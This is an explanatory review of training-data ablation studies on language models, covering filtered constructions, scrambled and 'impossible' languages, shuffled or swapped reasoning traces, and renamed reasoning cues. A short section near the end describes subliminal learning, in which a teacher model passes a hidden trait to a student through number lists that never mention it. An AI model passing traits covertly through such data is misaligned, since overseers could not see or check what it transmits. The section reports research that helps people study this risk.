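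The evidence seems strongest for a mixture, and the balance depends on the construction. The 10-point loss on "a sketch of lights" is easier to explain as damage to a general ability, since accuracy stayed high and the filter removed the construction regardless of which words it contained. The results for "ever" in questions are much weaker evidence of a rule, because even the model trained on the full corpus scored only 31 percent.

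Researchers can test a suspected general cue by changing it throughout the corpus. Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, did this for the choice between "gave the dog a bone" and "gave a bone to the dog". Both are grammatical, but English speakers tend to put the shorter phrase first. The correlation between phrase length and a model's choice had a strength of 0.43 after training on normal text and 0.24 after the researchers removed all the examples of both forms they could find. Also removing similar constructions lowered it only to 0.22.

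The researchers then reordered the phrases in the remaining sentences. Models trained with short phrases first kept the usual preference, while random order weakened it. When long phrases came first and each phrase ended with its main word, the preference reversed. The models had generalised to a construction they had rarely, if ever, seen, but they did so by applying a statistical preference about length from the rest of the corpus, not a rule about which sentences are grammatical.

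## Is scrambled language harder for a model to learn than natural language?

Small language models generally learn text with an irregular word order less easily than natural text, but reversing whole sentences makes little difference. These findings come from experiments in which researchers train and test a model on the same altered language, so the word order in the test is familiar. Most of the experiments described so far instead trained models on altered text and tested them on normal English. The aim here is to find out whether natural word order is easier to learn than arrangements that no human language has.

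### Possible and impossible languages

The linguist Noam Chomsky argues that people are born with a capacity specialised for language. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), such a capacity would predispose people to learn certain languages and make others impossible, whereas a general learner would have no reason to favour some grammatical rules over others. For example, grammatical rules depend on how words group into phrases, and linguists know of no language whose rules depend on counting words, such as one that puts "not" after the third word of every sentence.

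Kallini and colleagues quote a 2023 essay in which Chomsky and two coauthors wrote that language models "are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". If that is true, a model's success with English is weak evidence about how people learn English, because the model would have learned an impossible language just as well. But if models learn natural languages more easily than impossible ones, general learning abilities might explain some of what linguists attribute to an inborn capacity, since language models have no grammar built in.

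People can learn some "impossible" rules as well. *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously* (Mitchell and Bowers, 2020) describes a 2003 study in which Musso and colleagues taught German speakers altered versions of Italian and Japanese. In these versions, the negative word came after the third word of the sentence, and a question was a statement with its words in reverse order. The learners mastered both the real and the invented rules, but responded faster on the real ones. Activity in Broca's area, a brain region involved in language, correlated with learning the real rules but not the invented ones.

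*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), which shares authors with the 2024 study by Kallini and colleagues, uses that study's experiment to argue that a general learner can still have biases that suit language. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, treat learning as a matter of degree in both people and models. On that view, a model can resemble people if it learns impossible languages less easily than possible ones, even if it does eventually learn them.

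### Agreement in unnatural languages

According to Kallini and colleagues, Chomsky and others cited only one experiment for their claim, by Mitchell and Bowers. Mitchell and Bowers trained an LSTM on about 90 million words of Wikipedia and on three altered versions of the same text. Each sentence in the altered versions was ordinary English up to a randomly placed marker, where the alteration began. They tested whether the network chose the right form of a verb whose subject came before the marker.

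| Training text | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The man whose dog barks likes apples | 79.3% |
| Reversed after the marker | The man whose dog (marker) apples likes barks | 79.3% |
| One word repeated 23 times | The dog (marker) bark bark … bark barks | 73.2% |
| Words replaced after the marker | The man whose dog (marker) and copy Simpson | 75.6% |

In the last version, each word always has the same substitute, so the sentence keeps its structure but the network has to learn a second vocabulary. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. Mitchell and Bowers conclude that the network has no bias towards the kinds of grammar found in human languages.

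The results don't fully support the claim that scrambled language is no harder to learn than natural language. The averages come from four training runs, with standard errors of up to 4.6 points, so the experiment could have missed a real drop of several points. The network also got ordinary English at the start of every sentence, and accuracy at the end of training doesn't show how quickly it learned.

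Mitchell and Bowers also checked whether the network used the same weights for natural and reversed sentences. For each prediction, they calculated how a small change in each weight would affect the choice between singular and plural, then compared these patterns. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, a sentence and its reversed version scored about 0.7, while two different sentences scored close to 0. They contrast this with people, who seem to process natural and unnatural rules in different parts of the brain. But a sentence and its reversed version share a verb and opening words, which could account for much of the similarity.

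### English and its scrambled versions

Kallini and colleagues tested Chomsky's claim by tracking GPT-2 small throughout its training. They trained five models for each language, using the 100-million-word BabyLM text. The languages included the shuffled and partly reversed ones described earlier and one that reversed whole sentences. Two more had counting rules, in which the verb lost its ending and a separate marker for singular or plural appeared four tokens later in one language and four words later in the other. The comparison language put the same marker directly after the verb.

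The researchers measured perplexity on 10,000 test sentences in each model's own language. Clear differences appeared after about 500 training steps. Randomly shuffled text had the highest perplexity, followed by text with one fixed shuffle for each sentence length, and then by text shuffled within windows, where larger windows gave higher perplexity. Ordinary English had the lowest perplexity throughout. The reversed languages were much closer in perplexity to their comparison text, and the counting languages barely differed from theirs.

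*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports GPT-2's perplexity on a 10-million-word version of the same text. It was 23.2 on unshuffled English, 36.8 with a fixed shuffle for each sentence length and 42.7 with random shuffling.

Perplexity averages over every token, so it can hide differences in how well models learn a particular rule. Kallini and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted the verb markers. The model trained with the marker next to the verb predicted it best, and a marker four tokens from the verb was easier to predict than one four words away. That makes sense, since GPT-2's input is split into tokens and the model has to learn where words begin.

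But the models did learn the counting rules. The researchers replaced parts of a model's internal representation of a sentence with the corresponding parts from a sentence with a plural subject, then checked whether the model predicted a plural marker. In all three languages, the models carried the subject's number forward in the same way. The comparison model reached almost perfect results earlier, after about 1,500 steps.

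Hunter (2025), in *Kallini et al. (2024) Do Not Compare Impossible Languages with Constituency-based Ones*, objects that the counting experiment changed two things at once. The counting rule also moved the marker away from the verb, and a model might learn any distant marker less easily. A fair comparison would have a second language whose marker is also away from the verb, but in a place that depends on phrases. Hunter suggests the end of the verb's object:

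| Rule for the marker S | Example |
|---|---|
| Next to the verb | He clean S it with a big red broom |
| Four words after the verb | He clean it with a big S red broom |
| After the verb's object | He clean it S with a big red broom |

Kallini and colleagues compared the first two rows, but the claim about human language concerns the last two. In December 2025, Kallini and Potts still listed this as an open question. In the new language, a sentence like this one has a single-word object, and the marker ends up close to the verb. Distance could again explain the result unless the average distance from verb to marker is the same in both languages.

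### Do the results hold in other languages?

*Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiment to 12 languages from four families. All the models trained on translations of the same sentences, about 10 million words in English, so that the content was the same for every language. Every shuffle followed a fixed rule.

Natural text had a lower perplexity than all its altered versions in 11 of the 12 languages. In Italian, swapping the words in each pair gave a slightly lower perplexity, though the difference was not statistically significant. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, cite this exception as a reason to doubt that models can reliably tell the two apart. The exception is weak evidence because the difference is small and may be due to chance.

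Some natural languages have higher perplexities than altered versions of others, which is a bigger problem for using perplexity to tell possible languages from impossible ones. Natural Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexities than English shuffled in windows of three. When Yang and colleagues trained a classifier to separate natural from altered languages by their perplexities, it reached an F1 score of 0.75, where 1 is perfect. But perplexity is calculated per token, and the tokenizers differed between languages, so comparisons within one language are more reliable.

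Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, got a very different result. They trained GPT-2 on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia in each of nine languages and made six altered versions of each. When an alteration added a marker, they put the same marker in the comparison text. The natural language was easier to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, close to the 27 expected by chance (p = 0.892).

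The total combines alterations with very different results. Natural text was easier in eight of nine languages when the alteration swapped neighbouring tokens, but in only two when it reversed whole sentences and two when it swapped the first and third tokens. That last change leaves most of a long sentence intact, so there is little reason to expect an effect. Across the other three alterations, natural text was easier in 16 of 27 comparisons. The test also counts a tiny difference the same as a large one. The researchers apparently trained each model only once, since the 81 models took about 81 hours of computing at about an hour each.

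These weaknesses don't explain why Ziv and colleagues did not consistently find fully shuffled sentences harder to learn, when other groups found them much harder. One possible reason is that their models used whole words as tokens, whereas those in the other studies used subwords. Ziv and colleagues also left out the warmup, a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training. That seems a less likely cause, because Yang and colleagues report that changing the warmup did not alter the ranking in the 2024 study. Ziv and colleagues argue that a measure of what is easy to learn should not depend on such choices, which is a fair objection to using learning curves to explain why certain languages exist.

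Ziv and colleagues also found that difficulty varied much more between languages than between versions of one language. Russian and all its altered versions, for example, were harder than every version of most other languages. But a vocabulary of 50,257 whole words covers much less of a language like Finnish, where one noun has many forms, than of English, so this comparison partly measures how well the vocabulary fits each language. They acknowledge that languages with complex word forms may have been at a disadvantage.

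### Changing one rule at a time

Fully shuffled text is nothing like a human language, so researchers have also tested smaller changes. Yang and colleagues reordered only the words inside noun phrases. In one altered version, "the three fantastically interesting books" becomes "books three the fantastically interesting", an order that linguists have not found to be the usual one in any language.

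Text in each of the five fixed orders had lower perplexity than natural text in all four languages tested. A version that imposed the usual English order everywhere was easier than natural English, probably because it removed exceptions such as "a beautiful five days". Orders that exist in some language were not significantly easier than orders that don't. Randomizing the order within each noun phrase raised perplexity again, so the changes were large enough to affect learning.

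This is compatible with the finding by Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld that models preferred the human order of "these", "two" and "fluffy". Their training text left out the evidence about order, so the models had to rely on a preference of their own. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, every noun phrase showed the order, and the models learned it. A model can have a weak preference that matters only when the training data don't show which order is right.

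In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of word orders that are rare but possible. Languages that put the verb before its object, as English does, usually have prepositions, while languages that put the verb last, as Japanese does, usually put the equivalent word after the noun. The researchers broke one such pattern at a time. In one version of English, "in the house" became "the house in" and nothing else changed. They made five versions of English and five of Japanese, then trained GPT-2 small and a masked-word model on 100 million words of each.

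| Test | Versions where natural order did significantly better |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 6 of 10 |
| Choosing the right order in minimal pairs | 10 of 10 |
| Other grammar, tested with BLiMP and a Japanese equivalent | 6 of 10 |

The perplexity differences were small. All the models chose the right order for their own language far more often than chance, so they learned the rare combinations. Using both English and Japanese helps rule out the explanation that models just prefer one direction, because the same kind of change moves a word forward in one language and back in the other.

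Some of the disadvantage may come from mistakes in the altered text. People who checked samples found that the program usually made about 80 percent of the swaps it should have. Where it missed a swap, the original order remained, so the altered languages followed their rules less consistently than real ones do. Xu and colleagues compared their models with one trained on text stripped of punctuation and capitals in the same way, but this doesn't control for faulty swaps. Their significance tests also counted 12 stages of the same training run as separate results, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

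### From natural order to reversal

Mayer Martins and colleagues used the adjustable shuffle described earlier to vary word order from natural to reversed. They tested each model on sentences shuffled by the same rules as its training text. In all ten European languages, average surprisal rose as the order became more irregular, peaked around the point where every arrangement was equally likely, then fell as the order approached full reversal.

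Reversed versions had almost the same surprisal as their unreversed counterparts. The typical difference was about 6 percent of the increase that irregular order caused, and it slightly favoured the reversed versions. Kallini and colleagues also found that reversal was at most a small handicap. In contrast, *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reported that GPT-2 small ended with a loss of 0.83 on natural text and 1.81 on reversed text. That study trained one model per condition, and the larger studies found no such gap.

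Mayer Martins and colleagues found no significant difference between the harm shuffling does to languages with freer word order, such as Czech and Finnish, and to those with stricter order, such as English and French (p = 0.55). One might expect freer order to reduce the harm, but word and text statistics were better predictors. These included the share of the text covered by the 100 most frequent words, the length of words and sentences, and the number of different word forms.

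To test these predictors, the researchers predicted each language's surprisal using data from the other nine. The predictions explained 97 percent of the variation overall, but that figure includes the rise and fall in surprisal that all ten languages share. Within a single level of shuffling, they explained an average of 79 percent of the differences between languages. With only ten languages, the study can't show which property of the vocabulary matters or whether it causes the difference.

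### What does higher perplexity mean?

A model may have a higher perplexity on scrambled text for reasons unrelated to grammar. The most basic is the randomness that shuffling adds. For a sentence of ten different tokens, random shuffling could multiply even a perfect learner's perplexity by up to about 4.5. In the figures from Jia and colleagues, it multiplied GPT-2's perplexity by only 1.84. The added randomness could account for the whole difference, so results from random shuffles are not evidence that a model learns natural language more easily.

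Other designs exclude this explanation and several more:

| Possible reason for higher perplexity | Design that excludes it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The text is less predictable for any learner | One fixed shuffle for each sentence length | Still harder in most studies |
| The shuffle broke up words | Shuffle whole words | Still harder, but by less |
| The model can't tell which shuffle applies until the sentence ends | Shuffle within windows of a fixed size | Still harder, especially with large windows |
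| The altered text has extra markers | Put the same markers in the comparison text | Small or inconsistent differences |
| Related words are farther apart | Reverse whole sentences | Little difference in most studies |

Mayer Martins and colleagues found that shuffling subwords raised surprisal more than shuffling whole words did. The difference was largest in languages such as Finnish and Czech, where words tend to split into more subwords. Shuffling subwords also breaks up words, so it can make these languages look more dependent on word order than they are.

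The reversal result, in the last row of the table, is the most informative. Reversal keeps neighbouring words together and leaves phrases intact, but it produces sentences unlike those of the original language. If natural grammar itself made a language easier to learn, reversal should make learning much harder. Its small effect suggests that models mainly need related words to be close together, a property called information locality. Kallini and colleagues explain their results the same way. They point out that next-word training itself may produce this reliance on locality, and that people may share it because they also process language one word at a time.

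Locality might explain some of the results on rare word orders. In "she slept in the house", the verb is next to the preposition that links it to the noun. Changing the phrase to "the house in" separates the verb from the preposition. Xu and colleagues consider a general preference for simpler grammars a strong candidate explanation, since one rule can cover both verbs and prepositions if they come on the same side of their objects, but their experiment can't distinguish this from locality.

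Kallini and Potts propose testing this by changing the models. Transformers, unlike people, have effectively perfect memory for the earlier words in a passage. If reducing that memory made natural languages easier for models to learn relative to impossible ones, that would support locality as part of the explanation. Showing whether models also favour rules based on phrases would still require a comparison like Hunter's.

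### Larger models

Almost all of these experiments used small models. Jia and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion parameters and found that the gap between natural and altered English usually shrank. The table shows how much higher, in percent, perplexity was on altered text than on its comparison text.

| Altered text | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
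|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9 | 91.8 | 33.6 | 39.3 |
| Fixed shuffle for each length | 58.3 | 36.6 | 21.8 | 17.0 |
| Every other token first | 30.3 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 10.1 |
| Reversed after a marker | 9.9 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| Verb marker four words late | 32.9 | 13.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that large models rely less on grammar and more on meaning, and can therefore learn impossible languages almost as well as natural ones. But the Llama and Qwen models had already trained on 9 trillion and 18 trillion tokens, respectively, before training on any altered text. The experiment therefore tests how well a model that knows English adapts to a scrambled version of it, which only requires learning the rule that turns one into the other.

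Model size matters less than the comparison with GPT-2 suggests, because the three families also differ in their tokenizers and earlier training. Within the Qwen family, the gap for the fixed shuffle stayed at about 22 percent from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and fell only at 14 billion.

The gap for random shuffling grew with model size in both the Llama and Qwen families. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the loss of meaning, but the added randomness is enough to explain it, because larger models are better at predicting ordinary English but not a random order. Researchers would have to train large models on altered text from the start to find out whether size makes impossible languages easier to learn.

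## What happens when reasoning traces are shuffled or their cues edited?

Putting reasoning steps in the wrong order can remove most of the benefit of training a model on them, but in one experiment traces from unrelated problems worked as well as correct ones. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its answer, in which it breaks down the problem, calculates, and often checks or abandons an approach. Researchers commonly teach a model to write traces by fine-tuning it on another model's traces, which is called distillation. If the model's answers improve, it may have learned how each step follows from the last, or only how to write at length in a certain style.

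The method used for sentences can help distinguish these possibilities. Researchers alter the traces in the training data, keep the final answers correct where they can, and test whether the model still improves. The model has usually been trained on ordered text before it is trained on the altered traces, whereas the 2021 models that did well after training on shuffled sentences were trained on ordered text last.

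### Wrong content and wrong order

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 4,618 maths traces written by another open model. They then repeated the training with altered traces. To change the content, they used traces that ended in wrong answers, replaced digits with random ones, or removed sentences containing words like "wait" and "but". To change the structure, they split each trace into steps and shuffled the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from other problems. They left the solution at the end of each trace intact, including its short explanation.

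The table gives average accuracy in percent on four sets of maths problems.

| Training traces | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 54.2 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong answers | 63.1 |
| Sentences with "wait", "but" and similar words removed | 63.0 |
| 70 percent of digits random | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 2.7 |
| A third of the steps shuffled | 62.3 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
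| All steps deleted | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

(The paper gives 56.7 for the model without fine-tuning, but its four scores average 54.2.)

Training on traces with wrong answers lowered scores by 3.2 points, and shuffling all the steps lowered them by 10.2. Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters, while the content of its steps has little effect. The models trained on shuffled steps still wrote long responses full of the usual phrases, but the steps didn't connect. More than 92 percent of their responses opened with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", even though there was nothing yet to reconsider. After training on steps from other problems, a model might write "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

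The random-digit experiment is weaker evidence that content doesn't matter. If 70 percent of the digits are replaced at random, the correct digit still appears in 37 percent of places (30 percent untouched, plus 7 percent replaced by the same digit), and each wrong digit appears in only 7 percent. A model trained to predict the next token can still learn that the correct digit is the best guess. The arithmetic disappears only when every digit is random, and randomizing every digit did more damage than any change to the structure. It may also have taught the model to give random numbers as answers.

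Fully shuffled traces still helped compared with training on solutions alone. The model trained without any reasoning steps scored 49.5 percent. Correct traces added 16.8 points to that score, and fully shuffled ones added 6.6.

The result for wrong answers has held up. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 16 traces for each of 3,000 maths problems and divided them into 22,222 with correct answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. Averaged over several models, training on the wrong set gave 97.7 percent of the accuracy that the correct set gave, and 94.7 percent of the improvement. One model's accuracy on the problems whose wrong solutions it had trained on rose from 13 to 35 percent. But a trace with a wrong answer can contain a single mistake among many sound steps, so this mainly shows that occasional mistakes do little harm. *Shape of Thought*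 (2025) reports that model-written traces with wrong answers can work better than correct human-written ones, and suggests this is because they are closer to how the student model already writes.

### Traces from another problem

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) removed the connection between trace and problem altogether. They trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. For each candidate cell *n*, A\* adds the number of steps taken to reach it, *g*(*n*), to an estimate of the distance left, *h*(*n*), and explores the cell with the lowest total first. The trace lists each cell when A\* adds it to the candidates or finishes with it.

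In the swapped version, each of the 500,000 mazes came with the trace of a different maze, followed by its own correct path. The table gives the percentage of test mazes for which the model wrote a legal path to the goal.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Paths only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Same kind | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Without loops | Cave-like | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
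| Randomly placed walls | Same kind | – | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| Randomly placed walls | Cave-like | – | 62.1 | 95.4 |

The swapped-trace models never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were solving, so they can't have found the path by carrying out the search in writing. The result wasn't due to a lucky run either, since the two models trained on randomly placed walls scored 64.9 and 86.8 percent on mazes of the same kind with a different random seed.

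Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the traces' consistency matters more than their correctness. On a smaller training set, accuracy fell when they swapped only some of the traces and recovered when they swapped all of them. Another explanation is that a model learns to ignore traces that are always irrelevant but is misled by traces that are only sometimes irrelevant.

Neither explains why swapped traces are so much better than no traces. Swapped traces still contain many examples of coordinates, neighbouring cells and distances, which the model would otherwise have to learn from the paths. They also give the model more tokens to compute over before it answers. Training another model on meaningless filler of the same length would help separate these two benefits.

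The advantage disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an already pretrained model. On mazes without loops, it scored 99.7 percent after training on paths only and 98.0 percent after training on swapped traces. On mazes with longer corridors, those scores were 78.2 and 76.6 percent, compared with 99.3 percent after training on correct traces. Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with their main experiment, because the swapped-trace model far outperformed one with no fine-tuning. But training on paths alone worked just as well, so adding swapped traces did not improve accuracy.

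Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, ran a similar comparison on computer-generated maths word problems, where a program can check every step. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. Besides swapping traces, they scrambled all the tokens in the first sentences of each trace into a single block and left the later sentences intact. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

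| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| First 10 percent of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 |
| First 30 percent scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 |
| All scrambled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 |

Puduppully and colleagues emphasise that the swapped-trace model answered 82 percent of the problems correctly while writing traces that belonged to other problems. But the model without traces answered 88 percent correctly, so the swapped traces slightly lowered accuracy here. On the longest problems, both models scored little better than the 15 percent a model would get by always answering zero.

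A trace whose first few sentences are scrambled still contains the names and numbers that later steps need. With 30 percent scrambled, the model solved three times as many 15-operation problems as the model without traces, although none of its traces passed the checker. A trace can therefore help a model calculate even if parts of it make no sense to a reader.

### What differs between the tasks?

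The 2025 studies conflict less than they first appear to. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the traces most like swapped ones took every step from other problems, and training on them scored 5 points below training on solutions alone. The word problems and the pretrained maze model gave similar results. Unrelated traces were clearly better than no traces only for the maze models trained from scratch, which learned very little from paths alone.

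The form of the answer may also matter. A maze path is a long list of moves, so a model can work it out cell by cell as it writes the answer. The answer to a word problem is a single number, so the model cannot calculate further once the trace has ended. This fits the finding that the swapped-trace model solved almost every word problem with up to four operations, but only 30 percent of those with eleven.

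Swapping whole traces also preserves the order of steps within each one, while shuffling steps breaks it. These studies didn't train a maze model on shuffled search steps or a competition-maths model on whole swapped traces, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from the task and how much from the alteration.

A model may need ordered traces to learn how to write them, but may not need the order to find an answer in a finished trace. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* tested this by shuffling the lines of finished traces and making the model answer immediately. Accuracy on competition maths changed by at most one point in all three models, but two of them lost 7 to 10 points on programming problems. The maths traces usually contained the answer, so the model only had to find it. Hiding all the digits reduced accuracy to zero.

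### Turning "Chicken" into a reasoning cue

The opening words of a response can determine whether a model reasons. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) studied base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. One base model, Olmo-3-7B, solved 42 percent of 500 maths problems. When the researchers started its response with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", it solved 78 percent, slightly more than a version trained with reinforcement learning.

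"Okay" also opened about 83 percent of the reasoning traces in the model's mid-training data, a selected mix of text used late in pretraining. To find out whether this was the cause, Wang and colleagues repeated part of the mid-training on three versions of a 10-billion-token mix. They left the first unaltered and changed every "okay" to "chicken" in the second. In the third, they made the same change and also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in a collection of short questions and answers.

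The table gives accuracy in percent when the researchers supplied each opening word after a blank line.

| Opening word | Unaltered | "Okay" renamed | "Okay" also tied to questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None supplied | 13.8 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| Okay | 31.9 | 38.3 | 0.2 |
| Chicken | 2.4 | 37.2 | 40.1 |
| Hmm | 30.4 | 37.5 | 40.2 |

After the renaming, "Chicken" worked about as well as "Okay". Given an algebra problem and the opening "Chicken", the unaltered model made up a question about chicken nuggets, while the model trained on the renamed text solved the problem. That model still used "chicken" for a bird or food in ordinary sentences.

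Removing "okay" from the mid-training mix didn't stop it from working as a cue. One reason is that the model had already been through most of its pretraining, and "Okay" improved its answers even before mid-training. Leaving a word out of later text does little to make a model unlearn what usually follows it.

The model may also have had indirect evidence from similar words. "Hmm" opened only 13 of 148,607 traces but worked almost as well as "Okay", so a word evidently doesn't need to open many traces to become a cue. An experiment with another model, SmolLM3-3B, fits this explanation. Wang and colleagues edited its reasoning traces before it trained on them, and "Okay" scored 19.3 percent without the renaming and 19.0 percent with it. SmolLM3-3B could still have learned something about "Okay" from conversational text, so the experiment doesn't show which evidence it used.

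Tying "Okay" to questions had a different effect because it showed the model directly that questions can follow the word. Given the same algebra problem, this model wrote "Okay," and a new question about a different equation, then answered that question instead. In SmolLM3, the new association depended on where the word appeared. In the version with more reasoning traces, "Okay" scored 2.4 percent after a blank line but 25.0 percent after the marker that opens the model's thinking, where the word never appeared in the edited question texts.

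Deleting the cue did make Olmo less likely to write it by itself, as the probability that it would choose "Okay" after the blank line fell from 15 percent to about 0.00005 percent. But the model could still respond to the word when Wang and colleagues supplied it, which they would have missed if they had only let the model write freely.

As a side effect, the edits nearly doubled accuracy when no word was supplied and made the models begin more often with a worked solution, for reasons the study doesn't establish. But the main result also held over the full 100-billion-token mix, where "Chicken" scored 76.9 percent after renaming and "Okay" scored 75.1 percent.

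The same approach worked for an instruction. After the researchers changed "step by step" to "duck duck goose" throughout the 10-billion-token mix, accuracy with "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6.4 to 16.5 percent. Accuracy with "Think step by step" also rose, from 12.2 to 14.9 percent, although the phrase no longer appeared in the mix. *Hint Tuning* (2026) similarly reports that replacing meaningful tags in reasoning traces with arbitrary words made little difference, while removing the separators caused a sharp drop.

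### Shuffling numbers that carry a trait

Researchers have also used shuffling to locate a signal in lists of numbers. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a teacher model with a trait, such as an obsession with cats, continues lists like "845, 778, 982". *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains that a student model trained on these lists sometimes picks up the trait, although the lists never mention it. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that traits have also passed through code and reasoning traces.

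Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers within responses. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that this destroyed the signal. Shuffling keeps the same numbers in each response, so the signal must have depended at least partly on their order. Hadley and Gultepe give no figures for this test, so a weak effect may have remained.

The order here is unrelated to grammar, and probably to meaning. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another, whereas noise should have weakened it if the trait passed through meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives. They also describe earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues, who found that a small share of the tokens accounts for most of the transfer.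 If the trait changes the teacher's choice of number at those tokens, moving a number elsewhere would remove the context that made it informative.

The choice of numbers may carry part of the signal too. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that as subliminal learning improved during pretraining, the first number in a teacher's response became more predictable. Some teachers averaged only 1.0 to 1.2 numbers per response, which leaves almost no order to shuffle, so any signal in those responses would have to lie mainly in which numbers the teacher chose.

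## Which assumptions does the inference from these controls need?

Researchers draw one conclusion from a training-data ablation when the model trained on altered text fails and another when it passes. Both conclusions need assumptions that the comparison doesn't check by itself. The inference from failure goes like this:

1. A model trained on natural text passes a test, and a model trained on altered text fails it.
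2. The alteration removed nothing important apart from the target information.
3. The altered model didn't fail just because the test sentences were unfamiliar.
4. The difference would appear again with other random starting points and model sizes.
5. So models like these need the target information to learn to pass the test.
6. The target information helps on this test only by revealing structure.
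7. So the natural model has learned structure.

The inference from success is different:

1. A model trained on altered text passes the test.
2. The alteration removed all of the target information.
3. No other stage of training put it back.
4. So a model can pass without the target information.
5. The natural model passes in the same way as the altered one.
6. So the natural model doesn't use the target information either.

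One clear success shows that success is possible, so after a success researchers need repeated runs only to show that it is typical. When they remove a construction instead of word order, they usually stop at the fourth step and argue that the model must have generalised from other sentences. They then have to assume that a shortcut couldn't have produced the same score.

### Did the alteration remove the right information?

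If some of the target information is still in the text, a model may use it to pass the test, so a pass doesn't show that the model could do without that information. Shuffled text can retain some information about the original word order, and filters miss sentences. Even a perfect filter can leave the information behind, because other sentences may contain it in another form. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes this problem for experiments that delete parts of a model's input and retrain the model. If accuracy drops, the deleted parts were very likely informative. If it doesn't drop, they may have been useless, or the remaining parts may have contained the same information.

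Sindlinger and colleagues met this problem when they filtered facts as well as grammar. They tested whether a GPT-2 model could complete sentences like "X was born in Y" by choosing from a list that averaged about 32 answers. They worded each fact three ways and counted it as learned only if the model chose correctly for all three. For each fact that the full model knew, they deleted every training sentence that named both parts of it, such as Warsaw and Poland. For names with fewer than 30,000 mentions, they also deleted sentences that contained only one of the two.

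On 601 facts that the corpus supported well, accuracy fell only from 18.8 to 15.1 percent. But the filtered model got 52 of the roughly 113 facts that the full model had answered correctly wrong, so it must also have correctly answered about 30 that the full model had missed. Sindlinger and colleagues explain such gains by noting that, for example, removing the sentences about Warsaw makes the model less likely to give Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic, so it answers "Prague" instead.

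Models trained without the sentences that stated the known facts still reproduced more than half of those facts, while answers to unrelated questions changed. Some of the changes may be due to chance, since the researchers trained one model on each corpus and presented the text in a different order for each.

Researchers can read a sample of the remaining text to look for examples the removal missed. They can then remove other constructions they suspect could teach the same pattern, as Misra and Mahowald did for "a beautiful five days". Comparing the models trained with and without the removed text on each test question shows whether the removal affected anything it shouldn't have.

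Replacing sentences instead of deleting them makes it less likely that an alteration removes too much. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) describes two versions of Wikipedia in each of four languages. One contains only sentences that fit both a structural rule and a shortcut based on word order. The other replaces some of these with sentences that fit only the structural rule. Both versions have the same number of tokens, but the replacement sentences could still be longer or use rarer words, so a control with matched random removal is also useful. When the target is word order, an opposed ablation, like Zhu and colleagues' replacement of co-occurring words, at least shows whether the damage is specific.

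### Could a model pass the test without structure?

Suppose a learner chooses a singular or plural verb by counting whether the sentence has more singular or plural nouns, and guesses if there is a tie. It could learn this method from shuffled text, because "bark" appears in the same sentences as "dogs" whatever the word order.

Suppose also that the test has 1,000 sentences. In 900 of them, the subject is the only noun. The other 100 have a second noun that differs from the subject in grammatical number, as in "the keys to the cabinet".

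| Test sentences | Number | Correct by counting nouns | Correct by finding the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| One noun | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Two nouns that differ in number | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 1,000 (100%) |

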